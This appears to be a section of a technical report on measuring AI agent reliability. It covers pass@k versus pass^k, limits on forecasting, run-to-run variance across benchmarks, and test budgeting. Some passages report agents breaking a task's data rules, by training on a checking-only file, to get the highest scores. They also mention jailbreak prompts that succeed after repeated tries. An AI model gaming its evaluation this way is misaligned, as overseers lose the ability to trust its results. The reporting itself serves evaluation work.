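If a system can't check which answer is right, it has to choose one another way, such as taking the most common answer. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 maths problems. The model was right about 27% of the time on a single attempt. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, which is the score the system could achieve with a perfect checker. The most common answer was right on only 45%, about half as many, and that figure hardly improved after about 64 attempts. When the model's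 most likely answer to a problem is wrong, more attempts make that answer more likely to be chosen.

Refunds fail the other condition. An agent that sends $989.70 to the wrong card and gets it right on the second attempt has still sent the money to the wrong card. But the program around the agent can block a bad refund before any money moves. A rule check did this in Silva's run, so the failed attempt only used up some of the customer's patience. If a check caught every wrong refund in advance, the shop could let the agent make several proposals and score them with pass@k. But a rule about payment methods won't detect that the agent has returned the wrong tablet.

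pass^k is the better choice when every run counts. Anthropic recommends it for agents that deal with customers, who expect the agent to work every time. Security calls for it too. Prompts meant to make a model break its rules often fail once and succeed after many tries, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note. For a fraudster who can try k times, the chance of at least one success is pass@k, and it equals one minus the agent's pass^k at refusing. An agent that refuses a fraudulent request 99% of the time will refuse 50 independent attempts in a row with probability 0.61.

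In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects to most uses of pass@k on agents because it is "exponentially forgiving". An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. Users don't consider one success in ten tries a good result, and their work often has several steps that must all succeed. Brooker exempts simple tasks that have a reliable evaluator and no human in the loop, because the success rate improves exponentially with the number of attempts while the cost grows only in proportion.

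pass@k is a poor headline number for an agent that serves people, but raising k won't necessarily make an agent look good. A suite usually contains tasks that the agent can't do at all, so no k will bring its pass@k to 100%. This limit helps developers tell whether training has enabled an agent to do new tasks or made it more consistent on those it could already do. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five areas of business, for example from 0.48 to 0.62 in banking support. At k = 5 and k = 20, the difference in pass@k was too small to distinguish from chance, while pass^k improved more clearly. The training had mostly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already do. pass@k also helps to find faulty tests. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task 100 times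 out of 100, the task is usually broken.

The choice of score can also affect how a developer configures the agent. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 when they measured pass@1 and 0.8 when they measured pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a correct one. A developer who tunes a refund agent for a high pass@100 may therefore choose settings that make each run less likely to succeed.

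### Severity and the choice of k

Like the ordinary success rate, pass@k and pass^k don't measure how serious a failure is, so safety still needs a separate test. A shop can score that test with pass^k too.

The choice of k can change which of two agents scores higher on pass^k. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.8 on each attempt at any task, while agent B always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent A leads by 0.80 to 0.60 at k = 1 and by 0.64 to 0.60 at k = 2, but agent B leads by 0.60 to 0.51 at k = 3 and by 0.60 to 0.17 at k = 8. On pass@k, agent A leads at every k. A vendor who chooses both the metric and k can therefore often determine which agent ranks higher.

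It is better to choose k based on how people will use the agent. If the shop can detect a failure and automatically retry up to twice, starting afresh each time, pass@3 is the relevant figure. If about eight customers a week ask to move a gift card refund to a credit card, pass^8 on that task is the chance that the agent handles all of a week's requests correctly. If no particular k stands out, the tester can publish the curve from k = 1 to k = m.

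Agent B may be preferable because its failures are predictable, so the shop could send those types of request to human staff and let the agent handle the rest. Agent A is better if the shop can't tell in advance which requests will fail, because it handles more requests overall.

### Predicting scores beyond the k tested

The estimators work only when k is no larger than the number of runs per task. They can't estimate pass@20 or pass^20 from ten runs, because ten runs contain no group of twenty. Testers would like to know pass^100 without running every task 100 times, and they may hope that testing many tasks can make up for having few runs of each.

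With m runs per task, an evaluation generally can't determine pass@k or pass^k for k greater than m. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves this for tasks drawn at random from a larger population. The data consist of the shares of tasks with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m successes. If p is the agent's probability of success on a task, those shares determine the averages across tasks of p, p², and so on up to pᵐ, which are pass^1 to pass^m. They also determine pass@1 to pass@m. For larger k, they only limit the possible values. More tasks make the shares more precise, but only more runs per task make it possible to determine pass@k and pass^k for larger k.

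With one run per task, all three suites in the earlier table would have an 80% success rate, so a tester could not tell them apart. Two runs per task would separate those three, but other suites would still look identical. The next table shows three populations of tasks that give the same results in two-run tests, however many tasks the tester draws.

| How success probability varies across tasks | Both runs succeed | One succeeds | Neither succeeds | pass^8 | pass^100 |
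|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks at 1, half at 0.6 | 68% | 24% | 8% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 tasks in 17 at 0.85, one in 17 at 0 | 68% | 24% | 8% | 0.26 | almost 0 |
| A smooth (Beta) distribution | 68% | 24% | 8% | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Half the tasks in the first population never fail, while every task in the second sometimes fails. Any pattern of success probabilities that fits the two-run results has a pass^8 between 0.26 and 0.51. In exceptional cases, the two-run results determine pass^k exactly. If the two runs agreed on every task in an unlimited supply of tasks, each task would have to succeed always or never, so pass^k would be the same for every k.

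The third row shows what happens when a tester fills the gap with an assumption. Kazdan and colleagues developed the method to forecast pass@k. It assumes that success probabilities across tasks follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Given those numbers, the chance of s successes in b runs on a randomly drawn task is

C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β),

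where B is a standard mathematical function called the beta function. This is the *beta-binomial* distribution. The tester finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, and then calculates

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) and pass^k = B(α + k, β) / B(α, β).

For the two-run results in the table, the best fit is α = 2.4 and β = 0.6, which gives a pass^8 of 0.40.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in maths, programming and attacks on models' safety rules. They fitted the curve to a small part of each record and used the rest to check the forecasts, for k up to 1,000. The beta-binomial forecasts were closer to the measured pass@k than those from earlier methods. One earlier method, which involved fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the observed scores, often predicted success rates above 100%.

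The forecasts are still only as good as the assumed curve. Singh and Singh used data from the same kind of record to estimate how often Llama-3-70B would fail all 1,000 attempts at a problem. Without assuming any curve, they found that 16 attempts per competition maths problem would leave the answer anywhere between 0.003% and 7.6%, even with unlimited problems. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%. They then fitted a beta-binomial to the data for 64 attempts. It predicted 4.3% for the competition problems, where the full record indicated about 3.0%, and 0.001% for a set of 127 easier problems, where the full record indicated about 0.2%. The beta-binomial, a smooth curve with two parameters, could not account for the one very hard problem in the easier set, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than 20% of the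 time.

A Beta curve also gives no task a success probability of exactly 0 or 1, so its forecast for pass^k always falls towards 0 as k grows, and its forecast for pass@k always rises towards 1. If the refund agent handles half its tasks without ever failing, for example because the program makes the important decisions, the pass^k forecast will be far too low for large k. The method also assumes that attempts at a task are independent and equally likely to succeed, so it doesn't apply to an agent that reads about its earlier failure before trying again, or to an attacker who learns from each refusal.

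Singh and Singh also give a cruder bound that needs no curve, and it applies to pass^k if successes and failures are swapped. If a and b are the ends of a confidence interval for pass^m, then for any k larger than m, pass^k lies between a^(k/m) and b. Suppose a tester draws 200 tasks at random and runs each one eight times, and the agent succeeds in all eight runs on 100 of them. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for pass^8 is 0.43 to 0.57, which puts pass^16 between 0.18 and 0.57 and pass^80 between 0.0002 and 0.57. The range for pass^80 is so wide that it is almost useless, but it accurately reflects what the test supports.

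For a certificate, a shop that wants to rely on pass^20 should therefore pay for at least 20 runs per task. A forecast from fewer runs can help it decide whether the larger test is worth the money. As Singh and Singh recommend, anyone who publishes such a forecast should name the assumed curve, show how well it predicted results held back from the fit, and give the range that the data allow without assuming that curve.

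## How much results vary on agent benchmarks

In studies from 2026, agents with overall success rates above 50% succeeded in some runs and failed in others on anywhere from 4% to 82% of tasks. An agent operating a desktop computer got the same result five times in a row on almost every task. Another agent, doing office work for simulated companies, had mixed results on four tasks in five. With a range this wide, a shop can't look up a typical figure for its refund agent. It needs to know what makes results vary, and then measure its own agent.

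### Steady scores can hide unsteady tasks

Published scores for coding agents usually come from a single run per task. To measure how much such a score depends on luck, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks asks an agent to resolve an issue reported on GitHub, and the agent succeeds if its code passes unit tests. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the software around the model) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on every task.

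The best and worst of a configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, which measures how far a single score typically falls from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points. If a developer runs an old and a new version once each and the new one scores 2 points higher, the difference may be due to chance. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation, which rose in four of the six combinations of model and program and stayed the same in the other two. Ten runs are too few to establish that the rises are real.

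A few points may sound modest, but each score is an average over 500 tasks, in which most of the variation cancels out. Two independent runs of one task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the per-task success probability. The variance of the whole score is the average of p(1 − p) across the N tasks, divided by N. It follows that

share of tasks on which two runs disagree ≈ 2 × N × (standard deviation)².

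The coding model DeepSWE-preview, running in a program called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula gives 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 0.225, which means two runs disagree on about 22.5% of the 500 tasks, or about 112. The totals of two runs typically differ by only around ten tasks, but each run solves around 50 tasks that the other fails.

In five runs, the same agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5), so 37% of the tasks had mixed results. Devstral-2 was more accurate and more consistent in the researchers' own program, nano-agent, solving 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, which left 27% mixed. When Devstral-2 ran in R2E-Gym instead, its success rate fell from about 64% to 35%, and at temperature 0 the share of tasks solved was 25 percentage points higher with five attempts than with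 one. Variation therefore depends on the whole configuration, not just the model.

An agent's overall score can stay nearly constant between runs even when its results on half the tasks vary. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested programming assistants on 16 scenarios, each with a relaxed simulated user and an irritable one. They ran GLM-5.1 five times on each of the 32 combinations of scenario and user. Its overall quality score, which averages objective checks with ratings by a language model, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. On the objective checks, 15 combinations passed every time, one never passed, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

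Half the benchmark is unstable, which is too much to support Podivilov and colleagues' conclusion that the variation is concentrated in "a small set of unstable points". The variation is somewhat concentrated, because more combinations passed all five runs than would be expected if all 32 had been equally hard. With the average pass rate of 72.5%, that would be only about six. Still, fixing a handful of unstable tasks would leave most of the variation in place.

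In other tests, the variation comes from a few tasks. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured agents that operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They ran GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on 50 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. It got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no run on the other six. Even the partial-credit scores were identical across all five runs on 48 of the 50 tasks.

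The standard deviation of Astra's score was 1.8 points, compared with 1.5 for DeepSWE-preview. But Astra was tested on 50 tasks and DeepSWE-preview on 500, so one task was worth 2 points for Astra and only 0.2 for DeepSWE-preview. On average, any two of Astra's runs disagreed on 1.6% of the tasks, against about 22% for DeepSWE-preview. Judging how steady an agent is from the standard deviation of its score therefore requires accounting for the number of tasks. Astra's only two inconsistent failures happened in the same run. That would occur one time in five by chance, so it is weak evidence of a shared cause, such as a temporary fault.

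### Agents with the same success rate can differ in reliability

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest repeated test of work like the refund agent's. Each of 18 models ran 20 times on each of 507 tasks, or 10,140 runs per model. The tasks are set at five fictional companies, including an online shop, a hotel business and a car insurer. The grader compares the final database with the expected one and rejects runs with missing, wrong or extra changes. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message. The customer's opening message is fixed, but another language model writes the later ones, so they vary between runs.

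The table sorts the 507 tasks by how each of five models did over 20 runs.

| Model | Success rate | Tasks where all 20 runs succeeded | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks where no run succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

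Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have success rates too close to tell apart, but GPT-5.4 had twice as many tasks on which it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 also have nearly equal success rates, but Astra succeeded in all 20 runs on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 would rank above Astra if a shop could detect failures and safely try again, because it solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 71% for Astra.

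Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 falls from 66.50% on pass@1 to 47.53% on pass^20, and that Qwen3.8-27B reaches 89.35% on pass@20 but only 10.93% on pass^20. They use the shortcut formula for pass^20, which overestimates it. They accepted this bias because, with 20 runs, the unbiased formula gives zero to every task with a failure and so separates weak models poorly. By the unbiased formula, Qwen's pass^20 is 38 tasks out of 507, or 7.5%. Opus's published figure equals 241 out of 507, so it appears to come from the unbiased formula. The task counts in the table give comparable figures of 47.5% for Opus and 45.6% for Astra.

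In a sample of 79,853 failed runs on these tasks from 12 models, the agent made at least one change to the database and then ended the conversation normally 81% of the time. A shop that looked only for error messages or abandoned conversations would miss most of these failures.

Results also varied a lot between the companies. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of runs on the shop's tasks but only 50% on hotel bookings. GPT-5.4's success rates were much closer, at 76% and 68%. An average over all five companies is therefore a poor guide to how a refund agent will perform, because the agent handles only one kind of work.

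### The same actions in a different order

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times each on 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on the reduced set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. They scored *outcome consistency* as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, and averaged the scores over tasks.

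On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An overall score of 0.87 means that between 14% and 20% of the tasks had mixed results, and a score of 0.55 means that between 47% and 70% did. Because of a statistical error, an earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the overall score was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

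The corrected formula describes only the runs that took place, and it tends to give higher scores when there are fewer of them. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all succeed or all fail by chance. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

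*Trajectory consistency* measures whether the agent takes similar steps in each run. One version compares how often each type of action occurs. It applies the Jensen–Shannon divergence to each type's share of the actions in two runs, which gives 0 when the shares are the same and 1 when the runs have no action type in common. The other version compares the order of the actions. It takes the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run's sequence into the other's, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. In both versions, the score is 1 minus the average difference over all pairs of runs.

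Suppose the refund agent finds the customer, reads the account, reads the order and issues the refund. In a second run, it reads the order before the account. The two runs have the same mix of actions, so they score 1 on the first version. Turning one run into the other requires substituting two of the four steps, so the runs score 0.5 on the second version.

Rabanser and colleagues report that agents are generally more consistent in the types of action they take than in the order in which they take them, a result they call "what but not when". On the tracker, the 15 agents score 0.77 to 0.90 for action types and 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Part of this gap comes from how the two measures are defined. Each edit to a sequence changes the count of any one action type by at most one, so two runs can never score lower on action types than on order. The finding is therefore the size of the gap, which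 is between 0.09 and 0.19 for each agent.

Runs start to differ in wording much earlier than in action. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent typically differed by the fifth token at temperature 1 and by the 56th at temperature 0. In all their configurations, the first difference came within the first 1% of the trajectory. Almost every pair of runs takes a different path, so knowing that two paths differ does little to help predict whether their results will differ.

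One OSWorld task shows a harmless difference between runs. Astra had to clean up a list of film titles in a spreadsheet, and it got full credit in all five runs. In one run, it entered the formulas row by row, which took seven rounds of actions. In another, it filled the whole column with a single formula and saved the file in two rounds. Neither version of trajectory consistency distinguishes a harmless difference like this from a late identity check.

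### When the result is a matter of degree

Most agent benchmarks record only success or failure. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents the same task many times to see how the quality of their work varied. In each run, the agent received a program that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it could run up to 40 experiments to improve the program. The researchers then scored the resulting model on a million flights the agent never saw. The score is the probability that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original program scored 0.7148.

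One study paired three agent programs with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Leaving out runs that broke the rules, the highest and lowest of the six averages were only 0.0095 apart, while the standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107. The choice of pairing therefore affected scores less than chance variation between runs. If two pairings with the same language model were compared on three runs each, the worse one would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Scoring added almost nothing to the variation, because retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

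Variation between runs can hide a real improvement. Replacing one of the models with a larger one from the same family raised the average score by 0.0091, far more than chance could explain over about 150 runs of each. But someone who ran each model only once would still have seen the smaller one score higher 28% of the time.

Every run that followed the rules improved on the original program, the weakest by 0.0007. If any improvement had counted as a pass, all 302 of these runs would have passed, and the results would have shown no variation. If the pass mark had been 0.7412, about the median score, roughly half would have failed. How much an agent's results vary on a pass-or-fail benchmark therefore depends partly on where the pass mark falls within the agent's usual range of scores. This is a minor problem for refunds, where the money either reaches the right card or doesn't, but a serious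 one for something like a helpfulness rating.

Some of the differences in quality were also specific to the test. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from a later year, the improvement over the original shrank to a third and the spread between runs halved.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. In five of the ten, the agent trained its model on a file it was allowed to use only for checking results. These five runs scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. In the other five, the program made each prediction partly from the other flights in the batch, which the rules also forbade. No agent saw the hidden flights, so the high scores may reflect a real improvement from forbidden data.

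Choosing the best of several runs by score alone would therefore favour runs that broke the rules. A refund agent could take a similar shortcut by always refunding the card the customer asks for, which would probably make customers happiest. Such violations are also easy to miss in a small test. Five of the 52 runs of one pairing broke a rule, so three runs of that pairing would include no violation about 74% of the time.

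### Why the figures differ so much

The table compares the six studies. For Rabanser and colleagues, the shares of mixed tasks are the ranges worked out above from outcome consistency.

| Study | What the researchers ran | Runs per task | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Three coding models in two programs, 500 tasks | 10 | 27% and 37% in two configurations, counting five runs |
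| Li and colleagues | 18 models, 507 business tasks | 20 | 25% to 82% for the five models shown earlier |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 15 models, 191 research and airline tasks | 5 | 14–20% for the most consistent model, 47–70% for the least |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | Six pairings of agent program and model, one task | 52 | Not pass-or-fail; quality varied more within pairings than between them |
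| Podivilov and colleagues | One model, 32 programming sessions | 5 | 50% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | One model, 50 desktop tasks | 5 | 4% |

The results vary partly because the tests used different numbers of runs. An agent that succeeds at a task 95% of the time will fail at least once in 23% of five-run tests and 64% of twenty-run tests. The business tasks would therefore look steadier if the researchers had stopped after five runs, and the desktop tasks would probably look less steady after twenty.

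Task difficulty affects how much results vary, because they vary most when the agent succeeds about half the time. On the 50 desktop tasks, Astra is close to *saturation*, meaning it solves nearly all the tasks it can solve at all and fails the rest every time. The business tasks are harder for it, and it solved 129 of the 507 in some runs but not others. Rabanser and colleagues expected GAIA's medium tasks to be the most variable, but for most models consistency either rose or fell steadily from easy to hard. One likely explanation is that as tasks get harder, a weak model goes from sometimes succeeding to never succeeding, while a strong one goes from always succeeding to sometimes succeeding.

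Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Astra and Kimi-K3 had similar success rates on the same business tasks but very different numbers of mixed results. Training or design must also make some agents steadier than others, but none of these studies identifies how.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to act differently from one run to the next. Astra needed about six rounds of actions for a desktop task, and about eleven tool calls and a conversation with a customer for a business task. The two sets of tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of length. The spreadsheet example also shows that an agent can reach the same result by very different routes.

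The speed of the environment may also affect how much results vary. Aggarwal and colleagues repeated their test with a much faster connection between the agent and the desktop, and the number of tasks with varying scores rose from two to five. The faster system sometimes took a screenshot before the application had finished responding, so the agent could open a menu and not see it. A difference of three tasks could be chance, but the mechanism is plausible. A refund agent could have the same problem if it checks an order before the database has recorded a change.

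Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look either more or less consistent. A good agent fails every time if the answer key is wrong, and an agent that can find the answer key may succeed every time. A Princeton team found both kinds of problem in its GAIA tests. A missing software component made every task with a certain type of spreadsheet file fail. The correct answers were also in a file that the agent could open, and some agents found copies of them online. The team has since fixed these faults. Removing the faulty tasks from τ-bench raised the models' measured accuracy but didn't reliably raise their consistency, possibly because the models had been failing many of those tasks every time.

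Technical faults and simulated customers add variation that the agent isn't responsible for. For example, the agent may fail because the simulated customer invents an order number. Aggarwal and colleagues repeat runs that fail because of the infrastructure. Li and colleagues retry some failed requests but count any remaining system errors as failed runs. They also checked 19,390 messages from the simulated customer and flagged 6% because they contradicted the available facts or made important claims without support. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rate may be lower.

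### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues found that across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. If they are right, a shop can't simply wait for better models to make its refund agent dependable.

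The gap between gains in reliability and gains in accuracy may be narrower than it looks. Overall reliability in this study is the average of three scores, which measure consistency, how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success, and robustness to rewording and technical faults. Robustness is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, so it has little room to rise. From the lowest agent on the tracker to the highest, overall reliability goes from 0.69 to 0.87, which closes 58% of the distance to a perfect score. Accuracy goes from 16.7% to 80.0%, which closes 76%. Reliability still trails by this measure, but by less than the raw scores suggest. The average also leaves out safety, where recent models have improved markedly.

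Outcome consistency tends to fall and then rise as agents become more accurate. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80 because it fails most tasks every time. The ten agents with accuracy between 27% and 72% score 0.55 to 0.73, and the four above 74% score 0.81 to 0.87. When a model starts to solve hard tasks some of the time, it becomes less consistent even though it is more useful. A flat trend in consistency is therefore expected while models move through the middle of the accuracy range, and it doesn't imply that the next generation will be equally inconsistent.

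pass^k avoids this problem because consistent failure earns nothing, and on that measure the newest models look considerably better. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all 20 runs on 70 of the business tasks, and Claude Opus 5 on 241. Much of that gain came with a higher success rate, which rose from 32% to 67%. For OpenAI's models, reliability improved even as the success rate fell. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65% of runs and was perfect on 128 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% and was perfect on 231. Astra also failed 147 tasks every time, against 45 for GPT-5.4, so it gave up some occasional successes along with many occasional failures.

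The claim that reliability lags fairly described the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, but the later models Opus 5 and Astra don't fit it on these business tasks. This evidence comes from one benchmark, with one reasoning setting for each model, so the pattern may still hold elsewhere. It also doesn't show that these agents are dependable enough to run unsupervised. Claude Opus 5, the most reliable of the 18 models, failed at least one run in 20 on 266 of the 507 tasks.

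## Dividing a test budget between tasks and repeated runs

A shop with a budget of 500 test runs for its refund agent could test 500 different requests once each, or 100 requests five times each. Testing more requests covers more of what customers ask for, while repeating each request shows which ones the agent handles inconsistently. The better choice depends on what the shop wants to know, and a short formula gives the size of the trade-off.

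### Where the error in an average score comes from

Suppose a tester draws M tasks at random from the input distribution and runs the agent N times on each. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its observed success rate on that task has variance p(1 − p)/N. The average of p(1 − p) over tasks, written E[p(1 − p)], is the *within-task variance*. Averaging the success rates over M tasks divides the variance by M, so chance differences between runs contribute E[p(1 − p)]/(MN) to the variance of the overall score.

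Tasks also differ in difficulty. Even if the tester knew every p exactly, another draw of M tasks would have a different average. If p has variance τ² across the input distribution, the choice of tasks contributes τ²/M. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

Var(average score) = (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this decomposition to tests of language models, and Milletarì and Kundu derive it for agents.

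The number of runs, N, divides only the within-task variance, so more runs can make the score on a fixed suite precise but can't do the same for an estimate of performance on other requests. The US standards agency NIST calls performance on the fixed suite *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population of requests *generalized accuracy*.

The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for 100 tasks with τ² = 0.12 and a within-task variance of 0.12. These variances fit an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. The standard error, the square root of the measured score's variance, is the typical distance between that score and the true one.

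| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error for these 100 tasks | Standard error for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 3.5 |

If the shop instead spent 500 runs on 500 different requests, its standard error for all requests would be 2.2 points rather than 3.8.

The formula divides every term by M, so a 50-task suite is √10, or about 3.2, times as noisy as a 500-task suite with the same mix of tasks. The example's variances are realistic, since the results Bjarnason and colleagues reported for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym imply that τ² and the within-task variance were both about 0.11. With 50 such tasks instead of 500, the same agent's score would typically move by 4.7 points from run to run instead of 1.5.

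The formula assumes that the tester draws tasks independently. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error that was too small by a factor of 1.9. If a tester makes 100 refund tasks by rewording 20 requests, the suite may give little more information than the 20 original requests would.

A common mistake is to pool all the runs. If the tester treats five runs on each of 100 tasks as 500 independent results, the standard error is 2.2 points, which is too small for estimating performance on all requests and too large for estimating performance on the fixed suite. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mistake for 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. For a typical model, the pooled interval was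 about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99.

### When a new task is worth more than a repeat

For a fixed total of B runs, the variance is τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/B. Only τ²/M depends on how the tester divides the runs, so the tester gets the most precise estimate for all requests by running as many tasks as possible once each.

But tasks cost money too. Someone has to write the request, set up the customer's account and check the answer key. Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per task is then

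N* = √[(within-task variance × cost of a task) / (τ² × cost of a run)].

If a new refund task costs as much as 25 runs, the best number of runs per task in the example is √25 = 5. With a budget of 3,000 runs, the shop could afford 115 tasks run once (standard error 4.6 points), 100 tasks run five times (3.8 points) or 66 tasks run 20 times (4.4 points).

Running each task an unlimited number of times would narrow the example's confidence interval for all requests by 29%. In Zhou and colleagues' data, it would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Those models wrote each program in a single response, at a low temperature of 0.3, and about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. Repetition should help more when an agent's results vary as much as DeepSWE-preview's.

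Lowering the agent's temperature to make the score steadier is a poor alternative. When each run either succeeds or fails, the variance between tasks (τ²) and the variance within tasks add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. If the average stays the same, reducing the variance within tasks increases the variance between tasks by the same amount, and repeated runs can't remove that. Miller illustrates this with true-or-false questions on which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every p becomes 0 or 1 and τ² triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The tester would also be measuring a different configuration from the one customers use.

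### The intraclass correlation

The share of single-run variance that comes from differences between tasks is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.5 in the example. It is the same quantity as Bay and Yearick's measure of how concentrated a model's failures are, so it is 0 when all tasks are equally hard. The share of the variance that repeated runs can remove is 1 − ICC.

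Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed reporting the ICC alongside an agent's accuracy. In their main tests, they ran models 64 times on each question, using GAIA's 165 questions and 50 from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across GAIA's difficulty levels, and from 0.50 to 0.74 across models on FRAMES.

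An agent can have a higher ICC and still be less consistent. They interpret a higher ICC as greater consistency, so their advice to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC rises too is unsound. In their own results on GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.63. Yet the published variances imply that two runs of the same question disagreed about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed almost every question, so its results varied little between questions. Similarly, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task would be reliable but have an ICC of 0.

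Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for a stable ICC, and at least 32 for complex tasks. On the hardest questions, their estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Much of this drop occurs because they estimate τ² as the variance of the observed success rates, which also includes chance differences between runs. In the refund example with five runs per task, the observed rates would have a variance of about 0.144, so the tester has to subtract 0.12/5 to recover the true 0.12. Zhou and colleagues make this correction. In their data, two or three runs on half the problems predicted the ICC on the other half with an average error of about 0.1, which is accurate enough to plan a larger test.

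### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a new version of its refund agent is better than the old one. In a *paired comparison*, both versions attempt the same tasks, and the tester averages the difference in success rate on each task. A hard task lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels out. Miller gives the variance of the average difference as

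(ω² + σ²_A/N + σ²_B/N) / M,

where σ²_A and σ²_B are the within-task variances of the two versions and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between their success probabilities.

If each version has the variances from the example and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, ω² is 0.024. With 100 tasks and five runs per task, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points when both versions are tested on the same tasks, compared with 5.4 when each has its own set. Going from one run per task to five reduces the standard error of the paired difference from 5.1 points to 2.7, a larger reduction than for one agent's score for all requests, where it falls from 4.9 to 3.8.

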